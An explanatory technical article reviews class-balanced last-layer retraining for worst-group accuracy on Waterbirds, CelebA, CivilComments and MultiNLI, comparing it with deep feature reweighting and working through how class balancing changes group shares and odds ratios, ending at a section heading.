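# Class-balanced last-layer retraining and group robustness: are its gains implicit group balancing?

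## What are worst-group accuracy, class balancing and last-layer retraining?

Class-balanced last-layer retraining is a method for improving a classifier that does well on average but badly on some small part of its data. It freezes all of a trained neural network except the final layer, then refits that layer on data in which every class counts equally. Refitting takes little compute and often raises accuracy where the classifier was weakest. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) argue that this happens mainly because balancing the classes also makes the hidden groups inside them more equal. A dataset of birds illustrates most of the terms needed to judge that explanation.

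### A bird classifier that relies on the background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, and the rest on the opposite background. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, until it classified every training image correctly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was only 60.0%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

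In Waterbirds, the *class* is the type of bird, which the network has to predict. The background is a *spurious attribute*, meaning that it is correlated with the class in the training data but does not define it. A *group* is all the examples that have the same class and the same value of the spurious attribute. Waterbirds therefore has four groups, with a majority group and a minority group in each class.

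The network came out of *ordinary training*, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Each of the $n$ training examples has weight $1/n$, so a group's influence on the result depends on its *group share*, the fraction of the total training weight on its examples. Waterbirds on land make up 56 of the 4,795 training images, a group share of 1.2%.

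*Worst-group accuracy* (WGA) is the lowest test accuracy on any group. Average accuracy is a sum over groups, each weighted by its share $p_g$:

$$\text{average} = \sum_g p_g \cdot \text{acc}_g, \qquad \text{WGA} = \min_g \text{acc}_g$$

Average accuracy can be high even when WGA is zero. On the Waterbirds training set, a classifier that predicted "waterbird" whenever the background was water and "landbird" otherwise would be right about all 3,498 landbirds on land and all 1,057 waterbirds on water. Its average accuracy would be 95.0% (4,555 of 4,795), but its WGA would be zero because it would misclassify every bird in the other two groups. Less extreme failures are even harder to spot, because a classifier could get 40% of the waterbirds on land wrong and lose less than half a percentage point of average accuracy.

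(The average needs a little care. The Waterbirds test set has different group proportions from the training set, so Sagawa and colleagues weight the group accuracies by their training shares, and later papers mostly follow them. Without that weighting the imaginary classifier would score 50% on the test images.)

The WGA of ordinary training (ERM) also varies between papers. On Waterbirds with a ResNet-50, *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports 74.9%, well above the original 60.0%. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports 85.5%, using the setting with the best validation WGA out of 50 random ones. The meaning of a claimed gain "over ERM" therefore depends on which ERM result it is measured against.

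Newer models have the same weakness. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) tested SigLIP 2, a model trained on images paired with text, on Waterbirds without further training. Its accuracy was 72.4% on average and 50.9% on its worst group.

### The four benchmarks

Nearly all of this research uses three other datasets alongside Waterbirds. In CelebA, the task is to classify whether the person in a celebrity photograph is blond, and the spurious attribute is gender. In CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or neutral, and the spurious attribute is whether the comment mentions an identity such as a religion, race or gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify whether the second of two sentences contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. The spurious attribute is a negation word in the second sentence, because the people who wrote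 the contradictions often used words like "never".

The counts below are those of Hill and colleagues.

| Dataset | Class | Spurious attribute | Training | Share of training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird | land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 467 | 2,225 |
| | landbird | water | 184 | 3.8% | 466 | 2,225 |
| | waterbird | land | 56 | 1.2% | 133 | 642 |
| | waterbird | water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 133 | 642 |
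| CelebA | non-blond | female | 71,629 | 44.0% | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| | non-blond | male | 66,874 | 41.1% | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| | blond | female | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| | blond | male | 1,387 | 0.9% | 182 | 180 |
| CivilComments | neutral | no identity | 148,186 | 55.1% | 25,159 | 74,780 |
| | neutral | identity | 90,337 | 33.6% | 14,966 | 43,778 |
| | toxic | no identity | 12,731 | 4.7% | 2,111 | 6,455 |
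| | toxic | identity | 17,784 | 6.6% | 2,944 | 8,769 |
| MultiNLI | contradiction | no negation | 57,498 | 27.9% | 22,814 | 34,597 |
| | contradiction | negation | 11,158 | 5.4% | 4,634 | 6,655 |
| | entailment | no negation | 67,376 | 32.7% | 26,949 | 40,496 |
| | entailment | negation | 1,521 | 0.7% | 613 | 886 |
| | neither | no negation | 66,630 | 32.3% | 26,655 | 39,930 |
| | neither | negation | 1,992 | 1.0% | 797 | 1,148 |

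Some older papers label the Waterbirds groups differently from the table above. Idrissi and colleagues list the 3,498 images as waterbirds on water, and Kirichenko and colleagues make the same swap when they describe the data. The dataset's original description gives the smallest group as 56 waterbirds on land, which agrees with the table.

The *within-class group ratio* is the size of a class's minority group divided by the size of its majority group. It is about 0.05 for both classes of Waterbirds. In CelebA it is 0.06 among blond people and 0.93 among the rest, so CelebA has only one small group. That group has 180 test photographs, so when it is the worst group, each photograph changes the WGA by more than half a percentage point.

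The spurious attribute also predicts the class much less well in some of these datasets than in Waterbirds. In CelebA, about 24% of women and 2% of men are blond, so "not blond" is the better guess for both. Always predicting "not blond" would give 85% accuracy on the training data but a WGA of zero. Always predicting "neutral" on CivilComments would give 89% accuracy. On these two datasets, a classifier can do poorly on a group because the group's class is rare, even without using the spurious attribute, and class balancing directly addresses this imbalance.

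MultiNLI's three classes are almost equal in size, with 68,656, 68,897 and 68,622 training examples. In the other datasets, the larger class outnumbers the smaller by 3.3, 5.7 and 7.8 to 1, in the order of the table. Class balancing therefore changes almost nothing on MultiNLI, even though entailments with a negation make up only 0.7% of the data. This makes MultiNLI a useful control, because if retraining helps there, something other than class balance must be responsible.

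In the Waterbirds validation and test sets, Sagawa and colleagues split each class evenly between the two backgrounds, since the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure. They could do this because they were constructing the images themselves, and they warn that a validation set would normally be as skewed as the training set. An engineer who retrains a last layer on the Waterbirds validation images therefore gets even backgrounds within each class without balancing anything, although landbirds still outnumber waterbirds by 933 to 266. The CelebA validation set isn't balanced this way, and blond men make up 0.9% of it, as they do in the training set.

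CivilComments exists in two versions. The one in the table merges eight identity categories into a single yes-or-no attribute, which gives four groups. The other keeps the categories separate and takes the worst accuracy over 16 overlapping groups, which usually gives a lower figure because the groups are more numerous and narrower. Kirichenko and colleagues report a WGA of 70.1% for their method on the 16 groups. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) reports 78.8% for the same method on the merged version. The difference is not evidence of progress, because the two figures measure different things. Even specialists mix up the versions. Hill and colleagues list the 2022 paper by Kirichenko and colleagues among those that use the merged attribute, but that paper describes the 16 groups.

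### The last layer, and deep feature reweighting

A classification network has two parts. The *feature extractor* $e$, by far the larger part, is a stack of layers that turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers called features. The last layer is a linear classifier that computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the features. *Last-layer retraining* (LLR) freezes $e$ and refits the last layer from scratch, normally on data held out from the network's training. The data used for the refit are called the *retraining set*.

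Kirichenko and colleagues introduced the best-known version, *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), which gives every group equal weight in the retraining set. They first train the whole network by ERM, without balancing. Then they take validation data with group labels, keep all of the smallest group, and randomly subsample the other groups to the same size, which leaves 4 × 133 = 532 images on Waterbirds. They run these images through the frozen extractor and fit a logistic regression on the features, with a penalty that pushes the weights of irrelevant features to zero. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

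The effect is large for so little work. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA and from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both Waterbirds and CelebA, and by less than one point on MultiNLI.

DFR rests on the hypothesis that a network does learn the useful, or *core*, features in ordinary training, but its last layer puts too much weight on the spurious ones. A toy example with two features shows why this could happen. Let $y$ be $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird. Let the feature $c$ equal $y$, and let $s$ be $+1$ for a water background and $-1$ for land. The last layer computes the score $w_c c + w_s s$ and predicts its sign. In the majority groups $c$ and $s$ agree, so the score is $y(w_c + w_s)$, which has the right sign for any positive weights. In the minority groups they disagree, so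 the score is $y(w_c - w_s)$, which has the right sign only if $w_c > w_s$. With 95% of the data in the majority groups, most of the training signal concerns the sum of the two weights and very little concerns their difference. But in a group-balanced retraining set, the background carries no information about the bird, so the best $w_s$ is zero.

The toy does not explain why $w_s$ should end up larger than $w_c$, given that the bird is the more reliable guide. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, supply a reason. Linear classifiers usually come with a penalty on the squared size of their weights. If one rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, that penalty becomes

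$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

where $v_k$ is the rescaled weight on direction $k$ and $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the original features along it. Directions with a large variance are cheap to use. A spurious feature that varies a lot, as backgrounds plausibly do, gets picked up first. In simulations of this kind, Idrissi and colleagues found that an ordinarily trained classifier used the spurious feature to sort the majority groups and then memorized the minority examples from random noise, which is of no use on new data.

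The direct evidence for the hypothesis is good. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, then tested it on birds against a plain grey background. Its WGA was 93.7% on these images, up from 73.8% on the normal test images and close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. Even a network trained with no minority images, which scored 38.4% on the normal test images, reached 94% on grey, so it too had learned the information about the bird.

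Izmailov and colleagues compared ordinary training (ERM) with group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization), which trains the whole network to lower the loss of the worst group and needs a group label on every training example. On Waterbirds, group DRO with early stopping had a WGA of 90.7%, against 68.9% for ERM. After DFR refitted both last layers, group DRO had 89.9% and ERM had 91.1%. With refitted last layers, specialized training did not improve on ERM by more than a point or two on any of their datasets. Apparently the advantage of group DRO was also in the last layer.

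The part of the hypothesis that says ordinary training on the task teaches the core features deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because the networks in these experiments start from weights already trained on large general datasets. Izmailov and colleagues applied DFR to a ResNet-50 that had never been trained on Waterbirds and got a WGA of 88.2%. They conclude that Waterbirds is a poor main test of feature learning. MultiNLI provides better evidence that ordinary training teaches these features. On that dataset, DFR gave a WGA of 37.4% when applied to the pretrained language model BERT, and 73.8% when BERT had first been trained on the task.

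The hypothesis can also fail. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer. They retrain on features selected from all the layers and report significantly better WGA on several benchmarks. The refit also needs at least some minority examples. Zaazou and Thomas leave DFR out of their comparison on a version of Waterbirds with no minority images, on the grounds that last-layer methods are known to fail there. This is compatible with the 94% on grey backgrounds. In the toy example, if $c$ and $s$ agree in every retraining image, only the sum $w_c + w_s$ affects the fit, so nothing in the data favors the bird.

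### Three ways to balance

*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) defines three common ways to make classes count equally. The numbers in the definitions below are for the Waterbirds training set, which has 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds.

*Subsetting* discards data from the larger classes until every class is the same size as the smallest. For example, it keeps 1,113 landbirds, chosen at random once before training starts, and discards the other 2,569.

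*Upsampling* keeps all the data but changes how often each example is drawn. The sampler picks a class, with each class equally likely, and then picks an example from that class. Any given waterbird is therefore drawn 3.31 times as often as any given landbird.

*Upweighting* also keeps all the data, and changes the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(f(x), y) = w_y \cdot \ell(f(x), y), \qquad w_y = \begin{cases} \gamma & \text{if } y \text{ is the minority class} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

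Here $\gamma$ is the size of the majority class divided by the size of the minority class, so a mistake on a waterbird counts 3.31 times as much as the same mistake on a landbird.

Upsampling and upweighting are equivalent in expectation. Subsetting gives the classes the same relative weights but uses less data. All three methods can balance groups instead of classes if group labels are available, and the original DFR uses subsetting by group. On CelebA, Hill and colleagues consistently got higher WGA from DFR with subsetting than with upsampling or upweighting. Each method can be used either when training the whole network or when refitting the last layer, and the choice of stage matters.

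Idrissi and colleagues use SUBY for subsetting by class and RWY for upsampling by class, with SUBG and RWG as the group versions. "RW" stands for reweighting, so readers may assume these methods weight the loss, but they change the sampling.

### Why group labels are often missing

DFR needs a group label on every example in its retraining set. That is far fewer labels than group DRO needs, but often still too many. Annotating the attribute costs money, and where the attribute is race, religion or gender, recording it may raise privacy or fairness problems.

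Often nobody knows what the groups are. Izmailov and colleagues include a dataset of chest X-rays in which the task is to detect a collapsed lung. Most of the positive images show a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition, and networks trained on these images use the tube as a shortcut. They do much worse on patients who have a collapsed lung but no drain yet, who are presumably the patients doctors most want to find. Researchers have labelled drains only for the sick patients in the validation and test sets, so the number of drains in the training set is unknown.

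Some methods presented as needing no group labels still use them to choose among training runs. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy instead of WGA, the WGA of every method they tried fell by at least ten points, averaged over the four benchmarks.

Unlike group labels, class labels are already needed to train the classifier, so LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, proposed keeping the second stage of DFR but balancing the retraining set by class instead of by group. This method, class-balanced last-layer retraining (CB-LLR), reached 94% of the WGA that DFR gets with group labels, on average over the four benchmarks.

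## How is class-balanced last-layer retraining done, and how much does it gain?

LaBonte and colleagues compared CB-LLR with their own implementation of DFR, using the same training procedure for both, so the difference in WGA measures the gain from using group labels.

### The procedure

The steps below include the choices that LaBonte and colleagues made in their main experiments.

1. Set aside a retraining set that the network will not see in training. They used half of each benchmark's validation set, which comes to 600 images for Waterbirds, 9,934 for CelebA, 22,590 comments for CivilComments and 41,231 sentence pairs for MultiNLI.
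2. Train the whole network on the training set, starting from pretrained weights. They used a ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, and drew class-balanced batches at this stage too.
3. Freeze every layer except the last, and replace the last layer with a fresh one.
4. Draw class-balanced batches from the retraining set by upsampling.
5. Fit the new last layer to these batches by gradient descent, with a fixed penalty on large weights.

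In expectation, the last two steps look for the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ that minimize

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{y=1}^{K}\frac{1}{n_y}\sum_{i:\,y_i=y}\ell\big(W e(x_i)+b,\;y_i\big)+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, $n_y$ is the number of retraining examples in class $y$, $e$ is the frozen feature extractor and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. An example's weight, $1/(K n_y)$, depends on its class and not on its group.

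Every example needs a class label, in both the training set and the retraining set, but no example needs a group label. This holds even for the choice of settings, where many rival methods do use group labels, because LaBonte and colleagues tuned nothing. They took standard values from earlier papers and kept them for the refit, except that on CelebA they refitted for 100 passes through the data instead of 20. (The earlier papers worked on the same benchmarks, often with group labels to hand, so the borrowed values may suit these datasets better than they would suit a new one.)

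Refitting the last layer takes little compute. A ResNet-50 has more than 23 million parameters, but with two classes its last layer has only 4,098. LaBonte and colleagues pass each batch through the frozen extractor instead of storing the features in advance, so they still have to run the network forward, but they need no gradients for the frozen layers. Kirichenko and colleagues report that the refit takes minutes on a single GPU, even for large networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

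### Where the method came from

Refitting the last layer with balanced classes is older than DFR. *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Kang, Xie et al., 2019) studied datasets in which a few classes have most of the examples and many classes have few. Researchers already knew that balancing the classes during training helped on such data. Kang and colleagues wanted to know whether it helped by producing better features or only by moving the boundaries between classes.

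To find out, they trained a network without rebalancing the data, froze it, and trained a new last layer for ten passes with class-balanced sampling. They called this *classifier re-training* (cRT). One of their datasets, ImageNet-LT, has 1,000 classes, with 5 to 1,280 training images per class and the same number of test images for each. A ResNeXt-50, a relative of the ResNet-50, reached the following accuracy on it:

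| Method | Classes with over 100 images | 20 to 100 images | Under 20 images | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| Class-balanced training of the whole network | 61.8 | 40.1 | 15.5 | 45.1 |
| Ordinary training, then cRT | 61.5 | 46.2 | 27.0 | 49.5 |

Class-balancing only the last-layer refit raised overall accuracy by five points, compared with less than one point for class-balancing the whole training run. When Kang and colleagues also updated the rest of the network in the second stage, accuracy dropped to between 46.3% and 48.8%, depending on the learning rate. They concluded that imbalanced data might not be a problem for learning good features.

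They explain the gain by the lengths of the last layer's weight vectors, not by groups. In an ordinarily trained network, frequent classes tend to have longer vectors, so the network assigns too much of the feature space to those classes. After the balanced refit, the vectors were almost equally long. Shrinking the long vectors with a simple formula, without refitting, did nearly as well (49.4%). If CB-LLR works the same way, it could raise WGA just by correcting a bias against the rare class, whatever groups that class contains.

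Classifier retraining is still used as a baseline. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) combines it with a first-stage loss that already accounts for class sizes, and finds that balanced retraining still recovers accuracy on the rare classes.

Kang and colleagues refitted the last layer on the same images that had trained the network. In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues, with DFR, and Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, brought the idea of using separate data into group robustness at the same time. The latter paper built directly on the finding of Kang and colleagues that ordinary training yields good features. Nguyen and colleagues trained the network on one part of the training set and refitted the last layer on the rest, using group labels and group DRO for the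 refit. With 30% of the training set reserved for the refit, their WGA was 89.6% on Waterbirds and 90.6% on CelebA. Group DRO on the whole network, with group labels for the whole training set, gets 86.0% and 88.3%.

CB-LLR is in effect cRT on held-out data, but LaBonte and colleagues came to it from DFR, by asking how much of DFR's success depends on the group labels. They cite neither Kang and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues.

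### Results on held-out data

The table gives the WGA that LaBonte and colleagues report, as the mean and standard deviation of three runs. The first row is for a network trained with class-balanced batches on the combined training and retraining sets, so it uses all the data that the other methods use.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced training, no refit | 81.9 ± 3.4 | 67.2 ± 5.6 | 61.4 ± 0.7 | 69.2 ± 1.6 |
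| LLR without balancing | 88.0 ± 0.8 | 41.9 ± 1.4 | 57.6 ± 4.2 | 64.6 ± 1.0 |
| CB-LLR | 92.6 ± 0.8 | 73.7 ± 2.8 | 80.4 ± 0.8 | 64.7 ± 1.1 |
| DFR (their version) | 92.4 ± 0.9 | 87.0 ± 1.1 | 81.8 ± 1.6 | 70.8 ± 0.8 |

On Waterbirds, CB-LLR uses no group labels but does as well as DFR. Class balancing accounts for only part of the gain. The network trained on the training set alone had a worst-group accuracy of 72.6%, and refitting its last layer with no balancing already raises this to 88.0%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the evenly split backgrounds in the validation images.

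CelebA and CivilComments are better tests, since their validation sets are about as skewed as their training sets. On both, refitting without balancing is worse than not refitting. Adding class balancing to the refit gains 31.8 points on CelebA and 22.8 on CivilComments. CB-LLR then matches DFR to within noise on CivilComments but remains 13.3 points behind it on CelebA.

MultiNLI's classes are already almost equal in size, and class balancing adds 0.1 points there. DFR adds 6.2 points, so balancing could help, but the imbalance was within the classes, where class balancing could not correct it. Every version of CB-LLR also does worse on MultiNLI than the original network without retraining.

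LaBonte and colleagues' summary figure, 94% of DFR's WGA, is the mean of four ratios: 100% on Waterbirds, 85% on CelebA, 98% on CivilComments and 91% on MultiNLI. For the unbalanced refit, the ratios are 95%, 48%, 70% and 91%, with a mean of 76%.

This summary makes the method look better than it is, because it measures from zero and even a poor classifier starts well above that. By the same measure, class-balanced training with no refit achieves 85% of DFR's WGA. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between the unbalanced refit and DFR class balancing closes. It closes all of the gap on Waterbirds, 94% on CivilComments, 71% on CelebA and 2% on MultiNLI, differences that a single average hides.

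How the refit is balanced makes little difference. When LaBonte and colleagues used subsetting instead of upsampling, worst-group accuracy changed by less than a point on every dataset.

CB-LLR does not consistently beat other methods that train without group labels. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a second network with extra weight on the examples that an early version of the first network got wrong. In the results that LaBonte and colleagues collected, JTT has a WGA of 85.6% on Waterbirds, 75.6% on CelebA and 67.5% on MultiNLI. CB-LLR is ahead on Waterbirds, where it has the advantage of training on validation images with balanced backgrounds, and slightly behind on the other two. However, JTT uses group labels to choose its settings. LaBonte and colleagues also proposed a variant, SELF (selective last-layer finetuning), which picks its retraining examples by comparing two models and makes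 up much of the shortfall on CelebA and MultiNLI.

### The cost in average accuracy

A method that shifts weight toward rare examples will usually lose some accuracy on common ones. LaBonte and colleagues report these average test accuracies.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 90.2 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 81.8 |
| CB-LLR | 94.8 | 93.6 | 87.1 | 82.0 |
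| DFR (their version) | 94.9 | 92.6 | 87.5 | 81.7 |

Class-balanced retraining lowers average accuracy by less than a point on CelebA and does not lower it on MultiNLI. The 4.6-point gain on Waterbirds is probably an effect of how LaBonte and colleagues computed the average. Their 90.2% for ERM is far below the 97.3% that Sagawa and colleagues found by weighting the groups by their training shares. LaBonte and colleagues seem to have averaged over the test images without reweighting, and half of those images show a bird on the unusual background, so better accuracy on the minority groups directly raises the average.

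The method's main drawback appears on CivilComments, where average accuracy falls by 4.9 points, or about 6,500 more mistakes on a test set of 133,782 comments. This puts it below the 88.6% that a classifier would get by calling every comment neutral. Most of the new mistakes are presumably neutral comments that the classifier now marks as toxic, and whether catching more toxic comments justifies them depends on what the classifier is for. DFR's accuracy falls by almost the same amount, so group labels would not have prevented the drop.

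### Balancing the first stage is optional

In the main experiments, LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes both when they trained the network and when they refitted the last layer. They also tried balancing at each stage separately, which gave the following worst-group accuracy (WGA).

| Balanced training | Balanced refit | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
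| no | no | 87.5 | 45.4 | 54.7 | 64.5 |
| yes | no | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| no | yes | 92.3 | 71.1 | 78.4 | 64.7 |
| yes | yes | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |

Balancing the refit matters a great deal on CelebA and CivilComments. Once the refit is balanced, balancing the training too adds at most 2.6 points, about the size of the variation between runs. An unbalanced refit also removes the gain from balanced training. On CelebA, class-balanced training on the training set gives a WGA of 66.3%, but an unbalanced refit of the same network lowers it to 41.9%, close to the 44.1% of a network trained without any balancing.

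This agrees with what Kang and colleagues found for rare classes. On these benchmarks, balancing the classes in training changes the features little, and its effect is almost entirely in the last layer. LaBonte and colleagues point out that someone with an expensive model trained without class balancing, such as a large language model, can therefore get the benefit by refitting the last layer instead of training a new model.

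### The "free lunch" test

In the experiments so far, CB-LLR refits the last layer on a separate validation set. In practice, an engineer usually has one fixed dataset and has to decide whether to hold any of it back. In a second test, LaBonte and colleagues therefore split the training set at random, trained the network on 95% of it, and refitted the last layer on the other 5%, using class-balanced batches for both steps. They compared this with a network trained on the full training set with class-balanced batches. They then repeated the test with half of the validation set added to the training set before the split.

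| Data | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | No refit | 72.6 ± 3.2 | 66.3 ± 3.2 | 60.2 ± 2.7 | 67.4 ± 2.4 |
| Training set | 95/5 split | 72.4 ± 3.5 | 74.1 ± 2.1 | 80.7 ± 1.1 | 64.4 ± 1.1 |
| With validation data | No refit | 81.9 ± 3.4 | 67.2 ± 5.6 | 61.4 ± 0.7 | 69.2 ± 1.6 |
| With validation data | 95/5 split | 83.1 ± 2.7 | 71.3 ± 3.2 | 80.8 ± 0.2 | 65.6 ± 2.4 |

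LaBonte and colleagues call this a "free lunch" because it takes no more data, labels or computation than ordinary training. On the training set alone, WGA rises by 20.5 points on CivilComments and 7.8 on CelebA, does not change on Waterbirds, and falls by 3.0 on MultiNLI. The average gain over the four datasets is 6.3 points, or 1.5 without CivilComments. Hill and colleagues argue that much of the CivilComments gain comes from comparing against a model that class-balanced training had damaged.

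The flat result on Waterbirds is unsurprising because 5% of its training set is 240 images, of which about three would be waterbirds on land. Nguyen and colleagues skipped the 5% setting on Waterbirds in their own experiments because it gave them no minority examples.

These numbers don't match the paper's description of them. LaBonte and colleagues write that the split improves WGA on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments "by up to 17%". In the table above, Waterbirds does not improve when they use the training set alone, and the largest gain is more than 20 points. The description fits another set of results in the same paper, labeled as the best over four splits: 77.4% on Waterbirds, 73.0% on CelebA, 77.9% on CivilComments and 63.0% on MultiNLI. With those figures, Waterbirds gains 4.8 points and CivilComments gains 17.7. LaBonte and colleagues present both sets as the numbers behind the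 same graph, which cannot be right because the sets differ. They thank a colleague for catching an error in an earlier version of their code, so perhaps they reran one set and not the other.

*Saving a Split for Last-layer Retraining can Improve Group Robustness*, the workshop version by the same three researchers, already included the 17% figure in its abstract. On their conference poster, LaBonte and colleagues omit "up to" and state that holding out 5% of the data improves WGA by 17% over ERM, which is true of at most one dataset in four. The results for the fixed 95/5 split are better to rely on because, if "best" means the highest WGA, choosing the best of four splits requires group labels, and the test was meant to work without them.

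LaBonte and colleagues suggest that results on MultiNLI get worse because the network still needs more data, so holding any out is harmful. They advise holding out 5% only if the network's performance stays stable without it. As evidence, they report that adding the validation data raised the WGA of ordinary class-balanced training on MultiNLI from 67.4% to 69.2%. But that gain of 1.8 points took 20% more data, so losing 5% should lower WGA by well under one point, not three. The refit also lowered WGA from 67.4% to 64.7% in their main experiments, where the network had trained on the whole training set. Each figure comes from three runs, so none of these drops is certain, but WGA fell in every version of the test, which suggests that the refit causes the harm, not the missing data.

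The gains on CelebA and CivilComments are harder to explain. DFR is usually thought to work because its retraining set has better group balance than the training set. LaBonte and colleagues split the data at random, so both parts had the same group proportions apart from chance, and they balanced the classes for both the comparison model and the refit. Toxic comments that mention an identity, for example, had an expected 29% of the total weight in both. The refit gave no group a larger share than it already had, and it set only the last layer, using a twentieth of the data. Yet WGA on CivilComments rose from 60.2% to 80.7%. LaBonte and colleagues called the result "surprising and unexplained" and left the explanation to later work.

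## What does balancing the classes do to the groups inside them?

Hill and colleagues argue that class balancing amounts to partial group balancing. Every group lies inside one class, so a change in the weight of a class is also a change in the weight of its groups. How large that change is, and whether it goes in the right direction, depends only on the group counts. (The shares, odds and handicaps below are new calculations from the training counts that Hill and colleagues list, not published results.)

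### How the group shares change

Without balancing, a group's share of the weight is $p(y)\,p(g\mid y)$, where $p(y)$ is the fraction of the data in its class and $p(g\mid y)$ is the fraction of that class in the group. With $K$ classes, class balancing replaces $p(y)$ with $1/K$ and leaves $p(g\mid y)$ alone:

$$p(y)\,p(g\mid y)\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{p(g\mid y)}{K}$$

Balancing the classes multiplies the share of every group in a class by the same factor, $1/(K\,p(y))$. In CelebA, the factor is 3.35 for both blond groups, because blond people make up 14.9% of the training set, and 0.59 for both non-blond groups. Group balancing would give each group in the table below a share of 25%.

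| Dataset | Group | Training share | Class-balanced share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird, land | 73.0% | 47.5% |
| | landbird, water | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| | waterbird, land | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| | waterbird, water | 22.0% | 47.5% |
| CelebA | non-blond, female | 44.0% | 25.9% |
| | non-blond, male | 41.1% | 24.1% |
| | blond, female | 14.1% | 47.1% |
| | blond, male | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| CivilComments | neutral, no identity | 55.1% | 31.1% |
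| | neutral, identity | 33.6% | 18.9% |
| | toxic, no identity | 4.7% | 20.9% |
| | toxic, identity | 6.6% | 29.1% |

MultiNLI is not in the table because none of its shares moves by more than 0.1 points.

We can measure the remaining imbalance as the share of the total weight that would have to move between groups to make them all equal. Class balancing cuts this share from 39% to 10% on CivilComments, from 35% to 23% on CelebA, and only from 48% to 45% on Waterbirds. On MultiNLI it stays at 43%. So "implicit group balancing" describes the effect well on CivilComments, where each class is split fairly evenly between comments that mention an identity and comments that don't, but poorly on the Waterbirds training set.

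CelebA is in between. Class balancing more than triples the share of blond men, but that share starts very low. Balancing moves about 35% of the total weight to the blond class, and 33 of those 35 points go to blond women, who become by far the heaviest group.

On Waterbirds, class balancing raises the proportion of one minority group, waterbirds on land, because waterbirds are the rarer class, and lowers that of the other, landbirds on water. LaBonte and colleagues noticed this in their 2024 paper on class balancing, where subsetting the training set lowered WGA. They attributed the drop to subsetting removing landbirds on water, which shrinks that group's proportion. The proportion can't be the whole explanation, since upsampling and upweighting reduce it to the same 2.5%. Subsetting, however, keeps only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water, while the other two methods keep them all.

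In the Waterbirds validation set, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds, so balancing the classes also balances the four groups, at 25% each. LaBonte and colleagues ran CB-LLR on half of those images, which was in effect group-balanced retraining without group labels.

### Class balancing leaves the spurious association in place

Class balancing multiplies the weight of both groups in a class by the same factor, so it can't change the ratio between them. There are 6% as many blond men as blond women, and after balancing the men still have 6% of the women's total weight.

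Class balancing therefore also leaves the *odds ratio* between class and attribute unchanged. Among women in the CelebA training set, the odds of being blond are 22,880 to 71,629, or 0.32. Among men they are 1,387 to 66,874, or 0.021. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 15.4. Class balancing multiplies both odds by 5.7, giving 1.82 for women and 0.12 for men, so their ratio is still about 15.4.

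The odds ratio is about 359 on Waterbirds and 2.3 on CivilComments. On MultiNLI, the odds of contradiction rather than entailment are 8.6 times as high with a negation as without one. Class balancing leaves these ratios unchanged, up to rounding. Group balancing sets them all to 1, which is why Idrissi and colleagues expect it to remove the spurious correlation.

By some other measures, class balancing makes the association stronger. The ordinary correlation coefficient between being blond and being female rises from 0.31 to 0.48, because it depends on how common the classes are as well as on the odds ratio. Balancing also changes the better guess for a woman from "not blond" to "blond". Guessing by gender is then right for 71% of the weight, compared with 50% for always guessing the same class. Using gender can therefore help a refit on class-balanced CelebA data more than a refit on unbalanced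 data.

### What an ideal classifier does with these shares

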